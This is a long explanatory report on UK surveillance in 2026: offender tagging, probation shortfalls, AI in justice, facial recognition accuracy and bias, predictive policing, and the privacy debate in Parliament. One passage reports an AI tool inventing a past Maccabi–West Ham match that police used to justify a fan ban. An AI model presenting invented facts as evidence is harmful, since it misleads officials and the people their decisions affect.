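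Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates' *Electronic monitoring in practice*, published on 29 October 2026, covers police responses to breaches of bail as well as people under probation supervision. EconoTimes' *U.K. Inspectors Find Electronic Tags Were Often Installed Late* (2026) reports that inspectors examined a sample of 180 cases and judged that only 55 per cent of GPS and curfew tags were fitted promptly. About one person in five waited more than two weeks, and nearly one case in ten still had no equipment assigned five months after monitoring should have begun.

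Delays in fitting tags can be dangerous for victims. A woman told the Guardian that her former partner had left prison on 15 October without the GPS tag that a police liaison officer had promised. She said he had punched her in 2024 and come back the next day with a knife. She and her four children had moved into a static caravan. Delays can also be hard on people waiting for a tag, who may have to stay at home for long periods.

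HMPPS does not know how many people are going unmonitored. In March 2026 it was reviewing about 8,900 cases in which someone had an active tagging order but no tag, 24 per cent of everyone who was supposed to have one. Some were clerical errors, where the order had ended but nobody had closed the record. But the 8,900 did not include people whose tags had been disconnected for two weeks or more, whom HMPPS still counted as tagged. The agency considers it tolerable for up to 15 per cent of people with active orders to be unmonitored, and accepts that the real figure is probably higher. It also says its reviews of serious crimes by people under supervision have not found an increase linked to tagging failures.

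### Too few people to respond

Probation staff have to act on what tags show, and there are too few of them. In March 2026 the probation service was short of about 2,200 full-time staff, and HMPPS expected to be short of 1,500 in September, when the new releases were due to begin. The NAO had found that probation officers missed 31 per cent of their required appointments with offenders between 2023 and 2025 because of excessive workloads. HMPPS has paid for 183 specialist tagging posts since 2023, and the government has promised probation up to £700 million more a year by 2028–29, but new staff will come too late for the first people released under the scheme.

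The reforms will also give the police more work. The ministry expects about 4,200 more bail breaches a year to end in custody, some of them involving tags. Police chiefs put the cost of the tagging changes at around £20 million a year, and forces have received no extra money for them. Officers complained to the NAO that courts often set the same conditions again for people brought back for breaking bail. The NAO could not check this either, for lack of data.

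In October 2026 the Metropolitan Police, whose commissioner said it was dealing with more than 100 tag breaches a day, announced a trial of a more selective approach. Until the spring, officers will not act on a missed curfew or a flat battery lasting less than an hour unless the wearer seems to pose a particular risk. The force expects this to cut breaches needing police action by more than 15 per cent.

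This is a reasonable way to use scarce officers, and it addresses the auditors' complaint about treating every breach alike. But anyone on bail in London can infer from it that a short absence will probably have no consequences. The trial will be a fair test of Bentham's worry about loose inspection if the force counts how many 50-minute absences turn into longer ones.

Pia Sinha, chief executive of the charity the Prison Reform Trust, drew a similar lesson from the audit. In *PRT comment* (2026), she supported tagging in principle but questioned whether systems, staffing and oversight were keeping up with its "rapid expansion".

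### Does tagging reduce reoffending?

The best official evidence links tagging to less reoffending, at least for some groups. The ministry and HMPPS published three evaluations in 2025, which the NAO summarises. People with curfew tags on suspended sentences were about 8 percentage points less likely to have a proven offence within 12 months than a comparison group without tags. For people on community orders, the difference was about 11 points. GPS tags were associated with a reduction of about 7 points for some crimes, such as theft and robbery.

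If the tags caused these differences, they had a large effect for a fairly cheap measure. HMPPS puts the average cost of monitoring someone at £4,900 a year. But the NAO writes that tags were "associated with" lower reoffending, not that they caused it. Courts decide who gets a tag, and they may choose people with a stable home and a better chance of keeping to a curfew. A comparison group can allow for differences that appear in the records, such as age and previous convictions, but not easily for a judge's impression of the defendant. The size of the difference also depends on how reoffending is measured. A separate ministry evaluation of curfew tags used court reconvictions instead of police records and found smaller differences.

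There is less evidence so far that alcohol tags work. An interim evaluation of their use on people leaving prison found no statistically significant effect on how many were sent back for breaking their release conditions. The tags may still be useful, because detecting drinking could help someone stay sober while also giving officials more reasons to return them to prison.

Curfew tags record only whether people are at home at certain hours, yet their results are at least as good as those of GPS tags, which track people everywhere. The two groups had different sentences and crimes, so the figures do not show that curfew tags work better. But they raise the possibility that much of the benefit comes from keeping people at home in the evening, away from the places and friends that get them into trouble, and that a full record of their movements adds little.

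The evaluations also do not show how long any benefit lasts after the tag comes off, or which groups benefit most. The second gap matters more in the short term because it leaves the ministry little basis for deciding who should be tagged if there are not enough tags or staff.

### Where AI comes in

Mahmood told Blair that she had hoped to achieve her vision "by means of AI and technology", but so far the tags depend far more on people than on AI, which is mostly used elsewhere. The Ministry of Justice's *AI action plan for justice*, with a foreword by the prisons minister Lord Timpson, appeared on 31 July 2025, shortly before Mahmood left the department. Much of it concerns office work. The examples in SCL's *AI Action Plan for justice system launched* include transcribing meetings, scheduling prison places and answering questions from the public, and only one is about predicting what offenders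 will do.

That tool is meant to predict violence in prison, using information such as a prisoner's age and past involvement in violent incidents in custody. The Ministry of Justice says it will help officers judge the threat on a wing and step in early. The ministry also wants to use AI predictions to help decide which prisoners need tighter supervision.

Predictions of this kind are hard to check once staff act on them. If officers move a prisoner the software flagged and no fight follows, they can't tell whether they prevented one or the software was wrong. The records also depend on which incidents staff noticed and wrote down, so a man on a closely supervised wing may look more dangerous than an equally violent man on a wing with fewer officers.

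The ministry has also tried using AI to read messages on phones that prison staff have confiscated. Civil Service World's *'AI for all'* reports that the trial covered more than eight million messages from 33,000 phones. Prisoners use illegal phones to deal drugs and threaten people, so there is a good case for the searches. But the other person in the conversation is often outside the prison, and many of these people will be relatives or friends who have committed no crime. This is one of the few cases where the ministry's own plans, rather than critics' extrapolations from them, affect people who are not in its charge.

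The most immediate use of AI in probation is taking notes. Pilots showed that it could halve the time officers spent on notes, and the ministry planned to give the tool to all of them. The tool does not monitor offenders outside the probation office, but if it gives officers more time for the people they supervise, it may do more to address the system's real weakness than another device would. The ministry also plans to use AI to link an offender's records across different systems, which would give officers a fuller picture but also spread any error in one record further.

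AI could in principle pick out the few tag alerts that matter, but in February 2026 HMPPS was still unsure whether its systems were capturing and processing data correctly. Software can't reliably tell a dangerous absence from a clerical error if both look the same in the record. HMPPS has built a central store for the data and is working on several tools to make better use of it. The table shows the tools' status when the NAO reported in July 2026.

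| Tool or scheme | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Crime mapping | Compares GPS tracks with the locations of burglaries, thefts and robberies | On trial in 19 police force areas; national use planned from September 2027 |
| Tags for likely domestic abusers | Lets probation staff add monitoring to the conditions of release | On trial in eight probation regions; national use planned from September 2026 |
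| Tagging before release | Staff fit the tag while the person is still in prison | Pilot in six prisons; national use delayed to January 2027 |
| EM Data Insights | Gives probation officers quick access to tag data | Pilot planned for June 2026; national use planned for autumn |
| "E-surveillance" | Warns wearers almost immediately that they are in breach | Prototype; work paused until June 2026 |
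| Proximity alerts | Warns when an offender comes within a set distance of a victim's device | Early development; already in use in Spain, Italy and Australia |

Fitting tags in prison would probably do the most good soonest, because nobody would have to look for someone who may not be at home. The inspectors found the six prisons still doing it after the pilot had formally ended. "E-surveillance" comes closest to Bentham's thinking, though it is unfinished. Most of the other tools give officials more information, but this one would tell the wearer straight away that he had been detected, in the hope that he would go home without having to be fetched.

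### How close is this to "at all times"?

A charged GPS tag can give the state an almost continuous record of where its wearer is. In June 2026, at most about 16,000 people could be tracked this way. But an inspector in Bentham's lodge could see more than a prisoner's location. A man who spends the evening at home threatening his partner is keeping to his curfew, and neither a curfew tag nor a GPS tag would show anything wrong.

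No one normally watches the map of tag wearers' locations. Officials learn about most wearers through alerts, often the next day, and may decide to do nothing. If Mahmood's "can be" meant only that officials could look, the technology for tracking a person's location already exists. But the ministry lacks a reliable way to get a working tag onto everyone who should have one, and enough staff to look at the results.

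It comes nearest with the group it calls "specials", which includes some of the highest-risk offenders and people under terrorism restrictions. Serco has to report their breaches faster, and in April 2026 it scored 99.8 per cent on its target for monitoring them. There were 102 specials in September, about one in 270 of the people with monitoring equipment.

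## Watching the public: facial recognition and predictive policing

Mahmood's example from policing was live facial recognition, in which police check the face of everyone who walks past a camera to find a handful of people. UK forces scanned 8.6 million faces in 2025, up from 4.7 million the year before, according to Wilding's *The rise of facial recognition policing* (2026). Wilding writes for Liberty Investigates, a newsroom that belongs to the campaign group Liberty.

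### From watchlist to deletion

Before a deployment, the police compile a watchlist. Statewatch's *England* (2026) explains that it generally consists of custody photographs, taken after an arrest, of people the police now want to find. Watchlists can also include people who are not wanted. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) describes a registered sex offender whom officers had listed to check whether he was obeying a court order. A camera in Lewisham identified him in July 2025. He was using a private browsing app that the order banned, and he was jailed for 20 months. Wilding also found hundreds of children on watchlists, some as young as 12.

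The camera sits on a van or a lamppost. Software finds each face and converts it into a template, a set of numbers describing it. The software then compares this template with those made from the watchlist photographs and gives each pair a similarity score. Two pictures of the same person never match exactly, because the light, the angle and the person's age vary, so the police have to choose a threshold, the score above which the software treats two faces as a possible match. Raising the threshold means the software flags fewer people who are not on the watchlist but misses more wanted people.

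A score above the threshold sets off an alert. An officer then compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. After a stop, the officer still has to establish who the person is and whether there is any reason to arrest them.

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) says it immediately and permanently deletes the biometric data of passers-by who are not wanted. As long as the deletion works, the system, unlike a GPS tag, keeps no history of where they have been. The deletion does not affect what other cameras record. Statewatch points out that the police routinely film demonstrations and can run facial recognition on the footage afterwards.

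### One false alert in 470,000 faces

The Met tested cameras on lampposts in Croydon, south London, between October 2025 and March 2026. The cameras scanned 470,000 faces and produced one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, reports 173 arrests from the test. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, the cameras produced at least 174 alerts, including the false one.

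Dividing the false alert by the number of faces gives an error rate of about 0.0002 per cent, while dividing it by the number of alerts gives up to 0.6 per cent, nearly 3,000 times as high. Both figures are correct. The first is the chance that a shopper walking past will set off a false alert, and the second is the chance that an officer responding to an alert has the wrong person in front of him.

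The share of wrong alerts depends heavily on how many wanted people walk past. Suppose the software wrongly flags one innocent face in every 500,000. If a crowd of that size includes 200 wanted people and the software spots them all, one alert in 201 is wrong. If the crowd includes no wanted people, every alert is wrong, even though the software's error rate is the same.

Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that the British Transport Police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces on London's railways, which led to one false match and no arrests.

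| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 | About 1 in 300,000 | At most about 1 in 97 |
| Croydon pilot | 470,000 | 1 | 173 | 1 in 470,000 | At most 1 in 174 |
| British Transport Police trial | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 | Under 1 in 500,000 | Possibly all |

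The Met says none of its ten false alerts led to an arrest. Officers did not stop four of the people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. After an earlier mistake, Wilding reports, officers questioned Shaun Thompson, a Black campaigner against knife crime, for more than 20 minutes and made him show identification.

The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Even in a sample this small, if half of the people scanned had been Black, chance would produce eight or more out of ten only about one time in 18, and less often if the proportion was lower. The Met's answer therefore depends on who walked past its cameras and who was on the watchlists, since a list with many Black faces gives a Black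 passer-by more chances of resembling somebody on it.

There is no comparable figure for wanted people who walk past unrecognised, because the police don't know they were there.

It is also hard to say how much crime the cameras prevent. The Home Office reported a 10.5 per cent fall in crime in the Croydon area from the previous year. Wilding found that crime had risen in one of the places right beside the cameras and in three of the six neighbouring wards, which could mean that some of it had moved. The evidence on cost is weak too. Lindsey Chiswick, the national police lead on facial recognition, told the High Court that an arrest by traditional methods cost 53.9 per cent more than one using facial recognition. The Met confirmed to Wilding that the figure counted officers' hours but not the price of the technology.

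### Searching stored photographs

In retrospective facial recognition, an officer takes a picture of an unknown person from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media and searches for the face among about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says the police make around 25,000 of these searches a month. The software returns a list of the closest matches, which a trained operator examines. If the operator thinks one is right, an investigating officer is supposed to look for other evidence before acting on it.

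A search of stored photographs can wrongly flag anyone whose picture is in the database, wherever they live, while a live camera puts only passers-by at risk of a mistake. Many people in the database have no conviction. Wilding reports that in 2021 the government's biometrics commissioner found police forces keeping most custody images indefinitely, including those of people they had released without charge.

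On 4 December 2025, six days before Mahmood spoke to Blair, the Home Office published test results showing that this system was biased. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5, the software the database uses. Researchers took photographs of 401 volunteers and searched for them in a collection of about 180,000 images balanced by sex and ethnicity. The volunteer's own picture was in the collection for 3,513 searches and absent for another 3,914, where anyone the software returned was the wrong person.

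| Threshold | Right person found, when present | Wrong person returned, when absent: all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

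When researchers searched for Black volunteers who were not in the collection, using a threshold of 0.8, 5.5 per cent of searches still returned at least one possible match, usually someone of the same sex and ethnicity as the volunteer. This does not mean that the software misidentifies one Black person in 18. The rate for white volunteers was 0.04 per cent.

At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches, so there was no racial bias in false matches. But it found the right person in 87 per cent of searches for Black volunteers, 91 per cent for white volunteers and 98 per cent for Asian volunteers. A strict threshold protects innocent people but leaves more guilty people unidentified, and the rate of missed matches also differs by race.

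The Home Office acknowledged that the software was more likely to return people from some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances", but would not say which threshold the police use. According to its own summary, the software finds the right person over 99 per cent of the time at the police's setting. In the laboratory's results that happens only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where the differences between groups are large, which suggests that the police use a threshold in that range.

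Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the chiefs learned of it in September 2024 and raised the threshold for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches that gave a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent.

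Some of those lost leads must have been false, but probably not all. The laboratory used clear photographs, and raising its threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 removed most of the wrong matches and very few correct ones. A blurred picture from a shop camera may score poorly even against the right person, so a strict threshold would lose more genuine matches in practice. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test collection, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike.

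Nobody had told the data protection regulator, the ICO, whose deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office had already bought replacement software, which it said showed no significant bias and would be tested operationally in early 2026. In November 2026 the department said forces would be able to start using it in 2027.

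The government's main defence is that people check every match, a step the laboratory did not test. That check failed in the case of Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton whom police arrested in January 2026 for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. He spent ten hours in a cell. Wilding reports that when Choudhury asked the interviewing officers whether the suspect looked like him, they laughed at how little the two looked alike. Choudhury's picture was in the database because the police had arrested him by mistake in 2021, after somebody attacked him. Thames Valley Police told him that bias in the software might have contributed to the 2026 arrest.

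These results are for the stored-image search and should not be applied to live cameras, for which the Met uses different software. An earlier National Physical Laboratory test of the live system, summarised by MCTD, a Cambridge research centre, found no significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.6 or above. It did find differences below 0.6, and the Met had used 0.55 in its trials between 2016 and 2019. Scores from different products are not comparable, so 0.6 on this system is not necessarily laxer than 0.8 on Cognitec. Pete Fussey, who had studied the Met's trials, told Wilding that there was too little data to call the system free of bias.

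### Predicting offenders and places

The Telegraph's January report also covered predictive analytics, statistical or AI tools that estimate who is likely to offend or where crime is likely to happen. McCaffrey repeated its main points. Sir Andy Marsh, head of the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, wanted to use AI to identify the 1,000 men in England and Wales who posed the greatest danger to women and girls, a plan he called V1000.

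Marsh cited "data and case histories" showing that such men often move from one victim to another, and noted that they are hard to convict. A tool based on this reasoning would probably have to use allegations as well as convictions, since a man whose victims were too frightened to give evidence may have a clean record. Including allegations would make the tool more useful to the police, but also more likely to list someone because of a false or mistaken complaint.

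The closest thing to a test is the Met's smaller V100 programme, which began in March 2023. By November 2025 it had led to charges against 193 people for 2,395 offences, about 12 each. These figures don't show how many people the ranking picked out wrongly, how many dangerous men it missed, or whether detectives would have caught the same people without it. The charges were also for offences that the police say had already happened, so V100 is closer to ordinary detective work than to the arrests for future crimes in *Minority Report*.

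The government is separately spending £4 million on an interactive map of England and Wales, due by 2030, which will use AI and official data to show where knife crime or antisocial behaviour may break out. The map will identify places, so it could not by itself justify arresting anyone. The Home Office white paper *From local to national* (2026) also calls for analysts to use data that "predicts hotspots and prevents crime before it happens".

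Nobody yet knows how accurate the finished map will be, but much will depend on which records it uses. As with the prison violence tool, what gets recorded depends on who is watching. Officers who patrol an area more often will usually record more antisocial behaviour there, and the software may then send them back. Hospital records of stab wounds would be less affected, because people with serious wounds need treatment whether or not police are nearby.

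Forces were also testing about 100 AI projects, which were too varied to have a single accuracy rate. In Greater Manchester, officers were trying AI assistants that use criminal law and police guidance to help them at domestic violence calls. Another tool searches CCTV and doorbell footage for suspects and was reportedly 60 per cent faster than earlier methods. Marsh said this would "lower the bar" for using such searches to solve crimes. That benefits victims of minor theft, but it also means police will search more people's footage for less serious reasons.

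Most of the examples ministers gave Parliament were office tasks. In his letter of 4 February 2026, Katz listed transcribing interviews, classifying crime reports and removing sensitive details from video. He said the AI tools that national programmes provide for complex investigations had saved more than £42 million, and that one transcription tool had saved investigators an estimated 33,000 hours. These figures don't measure how often transcripts are wrong. Katz's examples did not include facial recognition or prediction, the two uses that had caused the argument.

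Another tool, which Wilding revealed in December 2025, comes closer than V1000 to watching everyone. It analyses records from roadside number-plate readers to pick out drivers making "suspicious" journeys, which requires processing the movements of drivers who aren't suspected of anything.

### The match that never took place

Some police AI errors involve invented facts rather than scores and thresholds. In 2025 West Midlands Police used AI to help make the case for banning supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, from a match at Aston Villa in Birmingham. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, the tool invented an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham. The force at first denied using AI.

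Someone could easily have checked whether two well-known clubs had ever played each other. A facial recognition alert comes with a pair of pictures for an officer to compare, but an invented fact can look like every other line in a report, giving a reader little reason to doubt it. The denial also suggests senior officers did not know how their own evidence had been put together. A rule that a human must make the final decision offers little protection if that person doesn't know which parts of the evidence came from a machine.

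### What the government promised to pay for

To address this sort of failure, the white paper set out plans for a national centre, Police.AI, to test tools before forces use them. The government's announcement of 26 January 2026, *White paper sets out reforms to policing*, promised a total of over £140 million for police technology. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026) lists £115 million over three years for AI, £26 million for a national facial recognition system and £11.6 million for live facial recognition. These add up to more than £150 million, so the government's total may leave one of them out.

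Many reports treated the £115 million as Police.AI's budget, as did the police themselves in Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026). But the white paper allocates the money to AI and automation across all forces, "including" the new centre. When the centre opened on 10 June, renamed PoliceAI, the government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* gave its funding as £75 million over three years. The £40 million difference may reflect spending on other AI projects, such as a £16.5 million scheme that includes transcribing emergency calls, rather than a cut.

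The figures for vans also changed. In January the government promised a five-fold increase in live facial recognition vans, from 10 to 50. By June it described the same 40 extra vans as "tripling current capacity", which would make sense if the police already had about 20. The Home Office had paid for the original ten, so the later figure probably includes vans that forces had bought themselves.

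PoliceAI's first big project is software that sorts and summarises digital evidence, which has little to do with watching the street. It will run trials in up to ten forces before extending the software to every force in 2027. The government says that in an early trial the software processed 800 hours of footage from a kidnapping case in three hours. It expects AI to free up to six million hours of police time a year, the equivalent of 3,000 officers. The centre will also test tools for accuracy and bias and publish a register of those in use, with a first version due by autumn 2026. The register could show the public which tools a force has bought, but it would not necessarily reveal mistakes such as an officer copying an invented football match into a report.

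### Cameras in late 2026

By June 2026, according to Statewatch, 14 forces in England and Wales had used live facial recognition. The Met first used it to police a protest that May, at a London march organised by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. More forces and towns followed in the autumn. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned a first deployment in Bath on 25 November, with equipment from South Wales. Police in Norwich first used the cameras on 21 November. Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026), a newsletter summarising local press reports, says they scanned more than 7,000 faces without a match. At Croydon's rate of about one arrest for every 2,700 faces, that many scans might have led to two or three arrests, but the Met chose Croydon partly because it has a lot of crime.

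At the Notting Hill Carnival in August, the police used facial recognition in a way that came close to Mahmood's vision for the justice system. They stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaking court orders or the rules on keeping the police informed. As far as officers could tell, the other 79 were complying. The police were supervising offenders in the community without tags, but to do this they had to scan the faces of other people at the carnival too.

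Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports that the Met also plans permanent cameras on Oxford Street, London's busiest shopping street, from December. In Croydon, the police switched on fixed cameras remotely when they had officers nearby to make arrests. If they do the same on Oxford Street, shoppers will have to look for a police sign to find out whether the cameras are on.

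## Offenders or everyone: the civil liberties objection and the government's reply

Critics of Mahmood's panopticon remark objected that surveillance built for offenders would spread to everyone else. They also argued that offenders have a right to privacy, so watching them at all times would be wrong even if the surveillance never spread. An unnamed government source answered both objections in The Telegraph, saying that the state would not watch people who were not criminals and that offenders "sacrifice" the liberty other people enjoy.

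Someone can accept either objection and reject the other. People who think burglars deserve no privacy may still worry that the cameras will end up pointing at their own street. Others may trust the government to watch only burglars, but think that even a burglar should be able to visit a doctor without an official knowing. Past cases can show whether surveillance tends to spread, but how much privacy a burglar should lose is a question of law and morals.

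### Who objected to the remark

In the Scottish Greens' *Greens call for Labour's 'panopticon' surveillance state to be rejected*, Maggie Chapman, a Green member of the Scottish Parliament, said that everyone was entitled to some privacy "regardless of their history or wrongdoings". She also said that the state would not limit this kind of surveillance to "potential or actual criminals". She thought its use would obviously spread, as it had with other forms of surveillance, but she did not name any.

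Chapman also warned against moving the burden of proof from the state to the individual. This has not happened in court, where prosecutors still have to prove their case however the police found the defendant. Her warning applies better to police stops. When a camera wrongly matched Shaun Thompson in London, officers made him show identification, so in practice he had to prove that he was not the man they wanted.

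Her other worry was a "chilling effect", in which people who feel watched speak less freely. She gave no evidence for it, and it is hard to measure what people have decided not to say. Wilding admits he once pulled his T-shirt over his face as he hurried past a facial recognition van, although he could think of no reason the police would want him. He had been writing about the technology for more than two years, so he may not be typical.

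Chapman said Mahmood "is calling for" the panopticon, but Mahmood was describing an aim from a job she had left. Scotland has its own prisons and police force, so Chapman was objecting more to the direction of the British government than to a plan for her own constituents. Pete Wishart, a Scottish National Party MP, also criticised Mahmood.

Jim Killock, executive director of the Open Rights Group, made a different argument in an interview for openDemocracy, part of which a listener who posts as MediaActivist (2026) transcribed. Killock said that if the government kept failing to reduce unemployment and build cohesive communities, it would turn to technology and surveillance instead, and move faster towards "genuine authoritarianism". On this view, confining one system to offenders would achieve little, because ministers with no other answer to social problems would commission another. The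 theory is hard to test, since every government fails to solve some social problems and most do not become authoritarian. But it fits the history of tagging, which ministers expanded because they ran out of prison places.

### What offenders give up

The government source had a point about sacrifice. Prison staff can enter and search a prisoner's cell and listen to most of his phone calls. A tag worn at home is much less intrusive, so an offender who wears one instead of being in prison gains privacy. This is probably the best argument for Mahmood's "virtual prisons", and Chapman did not address it.

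The argument works only for people who would otherwise be locked up. The Ministry of Justice expected to tag 8,000 more people a year on court bail. Some of them would otherwise await trial in prison, but others would await it at home without a tag, and they lose privacy and get nothing in return.

People on bail, who make up nearly half of those monitored, are also a problem for the source's promise about non-criminals. No court has found that they committed the offence in question, so they have not sacrificed their liberty by committing it. Some will have had earlier convictions, but the state was also tracking people who were not criminals in any legal sense. The source may have used the word loosely, to mean anyone caught up in the justice system, in which case the promise covers fewer people than it seems to.

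People convicted of crimes keep their right to privacy under human rights law. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply through the Human Rights Act 1998, protects private life, the home and correspondence, with no exception for offenders. A public authority may interfere with these for purposes such as preventing crime, but only if the interference has a basis in law and goes no further than necessary. In *Hirst v United Kingdom* (2005), a case about prisoners' votes, the European Court of Human Rights held that prisoners keep all their Convention rights except the right to liberty. In *Daly* (2001), the UK's highest court struck down a blanket policy that let prison officers examine prisoners' legal letters while the prisoners were out of their cells.

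The European court has also ruled on surveillance close to Bentham's design. In 2004 it rejected a complaint from Volkert van der Graaf, whom the Dutch authorities had filmed in his cell day and night after his arrest for killing the politician Pim Fortuyn. The court considered this a serious intrusion but accepted the reasons for it, which included preventing his escape. In *Gorlov v Russia* (2019) it sided with prisoners who were under constant camera surveillance, because Russian law did not set clear enough limits on the filming. So a state can sometimes watch a particular prisoner all the time, but it needs a clear law and good reasons beyond the fact that he is a prisoner.

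Some of this protection continues after the sentence. In *Gaughran v United Kingdom* (2020) the court ruled against police in Northern Ireland keeping a drink-driver's DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely. Under these rulings, a tag that a court orders for a few months, for reasons it can explain, is fairly easy to defend, but it would be very hard to justify keeping the state's eyes on every offender "at all times", whatever the offence or the risk.

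### Has surveillance spread before?

Chapman predicted what critics call function creep, the spread of a power or system beyond the purpose that justified it. Police custody photographs are a British example. In 2012 a judge ruled that the police were unlawfully keeping pictures of people they had released without charge. In January 2014 Alastair MacGregor, an independent watchdog and the first biometrics commissioner, heard that forces were exploring plans to make their photographs searchable by face.

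Wilding reports that three months later, MacGregor learned at a meeting of police chiefs that forces had already uploaded 12 million pictures and switched on the search five days earlier. His job covered only DNA and fingerprints, so all he could do was write a worried letter.

The police made 3,360 of these searches in 2014 and nearly 20,000 in 2021. After a software upgrade, the number rose to 85,000 in 2022. The current rate is 25,000 a month, or about 300,000 a year, roughly 90 times the 2014 figure. No law specifically about facial recognition authorised these searches. In 2023, forces were still keeping pictures of people without convictions, which Fraser Sampson, then the commissioner, told Wilding "really isn't good enough".

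The searches also spread to people the police had never arrested. Wilding found that forces had been secretly using facial recognition to search the passport and immigration databases. In April 2026 he wrote that the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, would let them search driving licence photographs as well.

The Home Office also widened its use of GPS tags. It had used them mainly on foreign offenders facing deportation, but in 2022 it began a pilot for up to 600 migrants who had arrived in the UK by irregular routes. In March 2024 the ICO, the data protection regulator, found that the pilot broke the law because the department had not properly assessed how intrusive the tracking was.

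Live facial recognition is now moving from policing into immigration control. Harkness (2026), in *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister*, describes a trial at Holyhead ferry port that led to three arrests in nine days. The Home Office then planned to put cameras in public places and transport hubs to look for people who had overstayed their visas or come back after removal. Knowingly overstaying a visa is a crime, so the department could say it is still looking for offenders. But a longer watchlist gives officials a reason to put cameras in more places, where they will scan more people who are not on the list. Harkness adds that the documents setting out the plans disappeared from the government's website the day after the press reported them.

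In other cases, court rulings led to cutbacks. In *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against keeping the DNA profiles of people who had not been convicted. Parliament changed the law in 2012, and the authorities deleted more than 1.7 million profiles. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition had breached privacy, data protection and equality law. Forces stopped using the cameras for nearly two years, but later brought them back in greater numbers. Campaigners and journalists also look for systems that have spread, so databases that have kept to their original purpose get little coverage.

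Function creep is therefore common enough to take seriously, though it is not inevitable. In both cases where the authorities retreated, a court had ruled against them. A minister's assurance is a much weaker limit than a court ruling. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that in November 2026 Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said she "would not expect" the police to use the cameras to find someone with an unpaid parking fine. She also promised legal "parameters and principles", and a law could make that limit binding.

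How far a surveillance system can spread also depends on how it works. Someone has to fit each GPS tag, under an order naming the wearer, and monitoring costs an average of £4,900 per person a year. Tagging a million people would cost nearly £5 billion a year, so tags are a poor way to watch the whole population. A live facial recognition camera scans everyone who passes it from its first day, and the police can give it a new purpose by adding names to the watchlist. The police were already scanning millions of faces a year when Mahmood spoke to Blair, so cameras did not follow the sequence Chapman expected, in which the state would start with offenders and move on to the public.

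### The House of Lords on 20 January

The remark came up in Parliament during a debate on digital identity on 20 January, two days after The Telegraph's report. Peers were going through the Crime and Policing Bill line by line, and Lord Davies of Gower, a Conservative and former London police officer, proposed an amendment to stop the police from requiring anyone to show a digital identity card. The government had just dropped its plan to make digital ID compulsory for people who wanted to work. Davies welcomed this but wanted a safeguard in case the policy returned.

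Baroness Fox of Buckley also welcomed the retreat, but said the amendment fitted into wider concerns about "a surveillance state", including the planned spread of live facial recognition. She then read out Mahmood's words, starting after "When I was in justice", and called them "a rather chilling declaration". She dated the interview to "last week", though it had taken place almost six weeks earlier. She also took Mahmood's enthusiasm for AI to mean that digital ID was "not totally off the table", and asked the minister for reassurance about the broader use of technology and surveillance.

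Shami Chakrabarti had seen the same quotation on social media and assumed it was fake. She said she could not believe it had come from a Labour cabinet minister, "even from a Home Secretary", and joked that funny things happen to people who go into the Home Office, where she had once worked. She asked for an assurance that there was "no question of building a total surveillance state or, indeed, Bentham's panopticon".

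The third speaker, the Liberal Democrat Baroness Brinton, focused more on databases. She reminded Davies that about three years earlier, under his party, the Home Office had tried to get access to driving licence data and to the medical data of anyone who happened to be at the scene of a possible crime. She repeated a warning from the campaign group Big Brother Watch that facial recognition searches of driving licence pictures would put most law-abiding people in a permanent digital line-up, and asked the minister to confirm that this would not happen.

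Lord Katz, replying for the government, said that nobody would have to get a digital ID and that the police would not ask for it during a stop and search. He added that data protection law requires any police use of personal data to be necessary, proportionate and for a specific purpose. He acknowledged that all three women had raised the danger of a surveillance state, and replied that "the new digital ID will not be used for mass surveillance of the population". He did not mention Mahmood, Bentham or AI.

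Fox stood up again to ask whether digital ID was "back on". She said she usually wanted to tell campaigners not to be too paranoid, but was now getting paranoid herself. Katz replied that he was not sure his briefing covered all her points, but confirmed that the government still intended to introduce the scheme. He said the safeguards would be the same as for police access to the passport and immigration databases, which he said happened only where lawful, necessary and proportionate. But Wilding had found the police secretly searching those same databases by face. Davies said he was still unclear about what the government planned, and withdrew his amendment.

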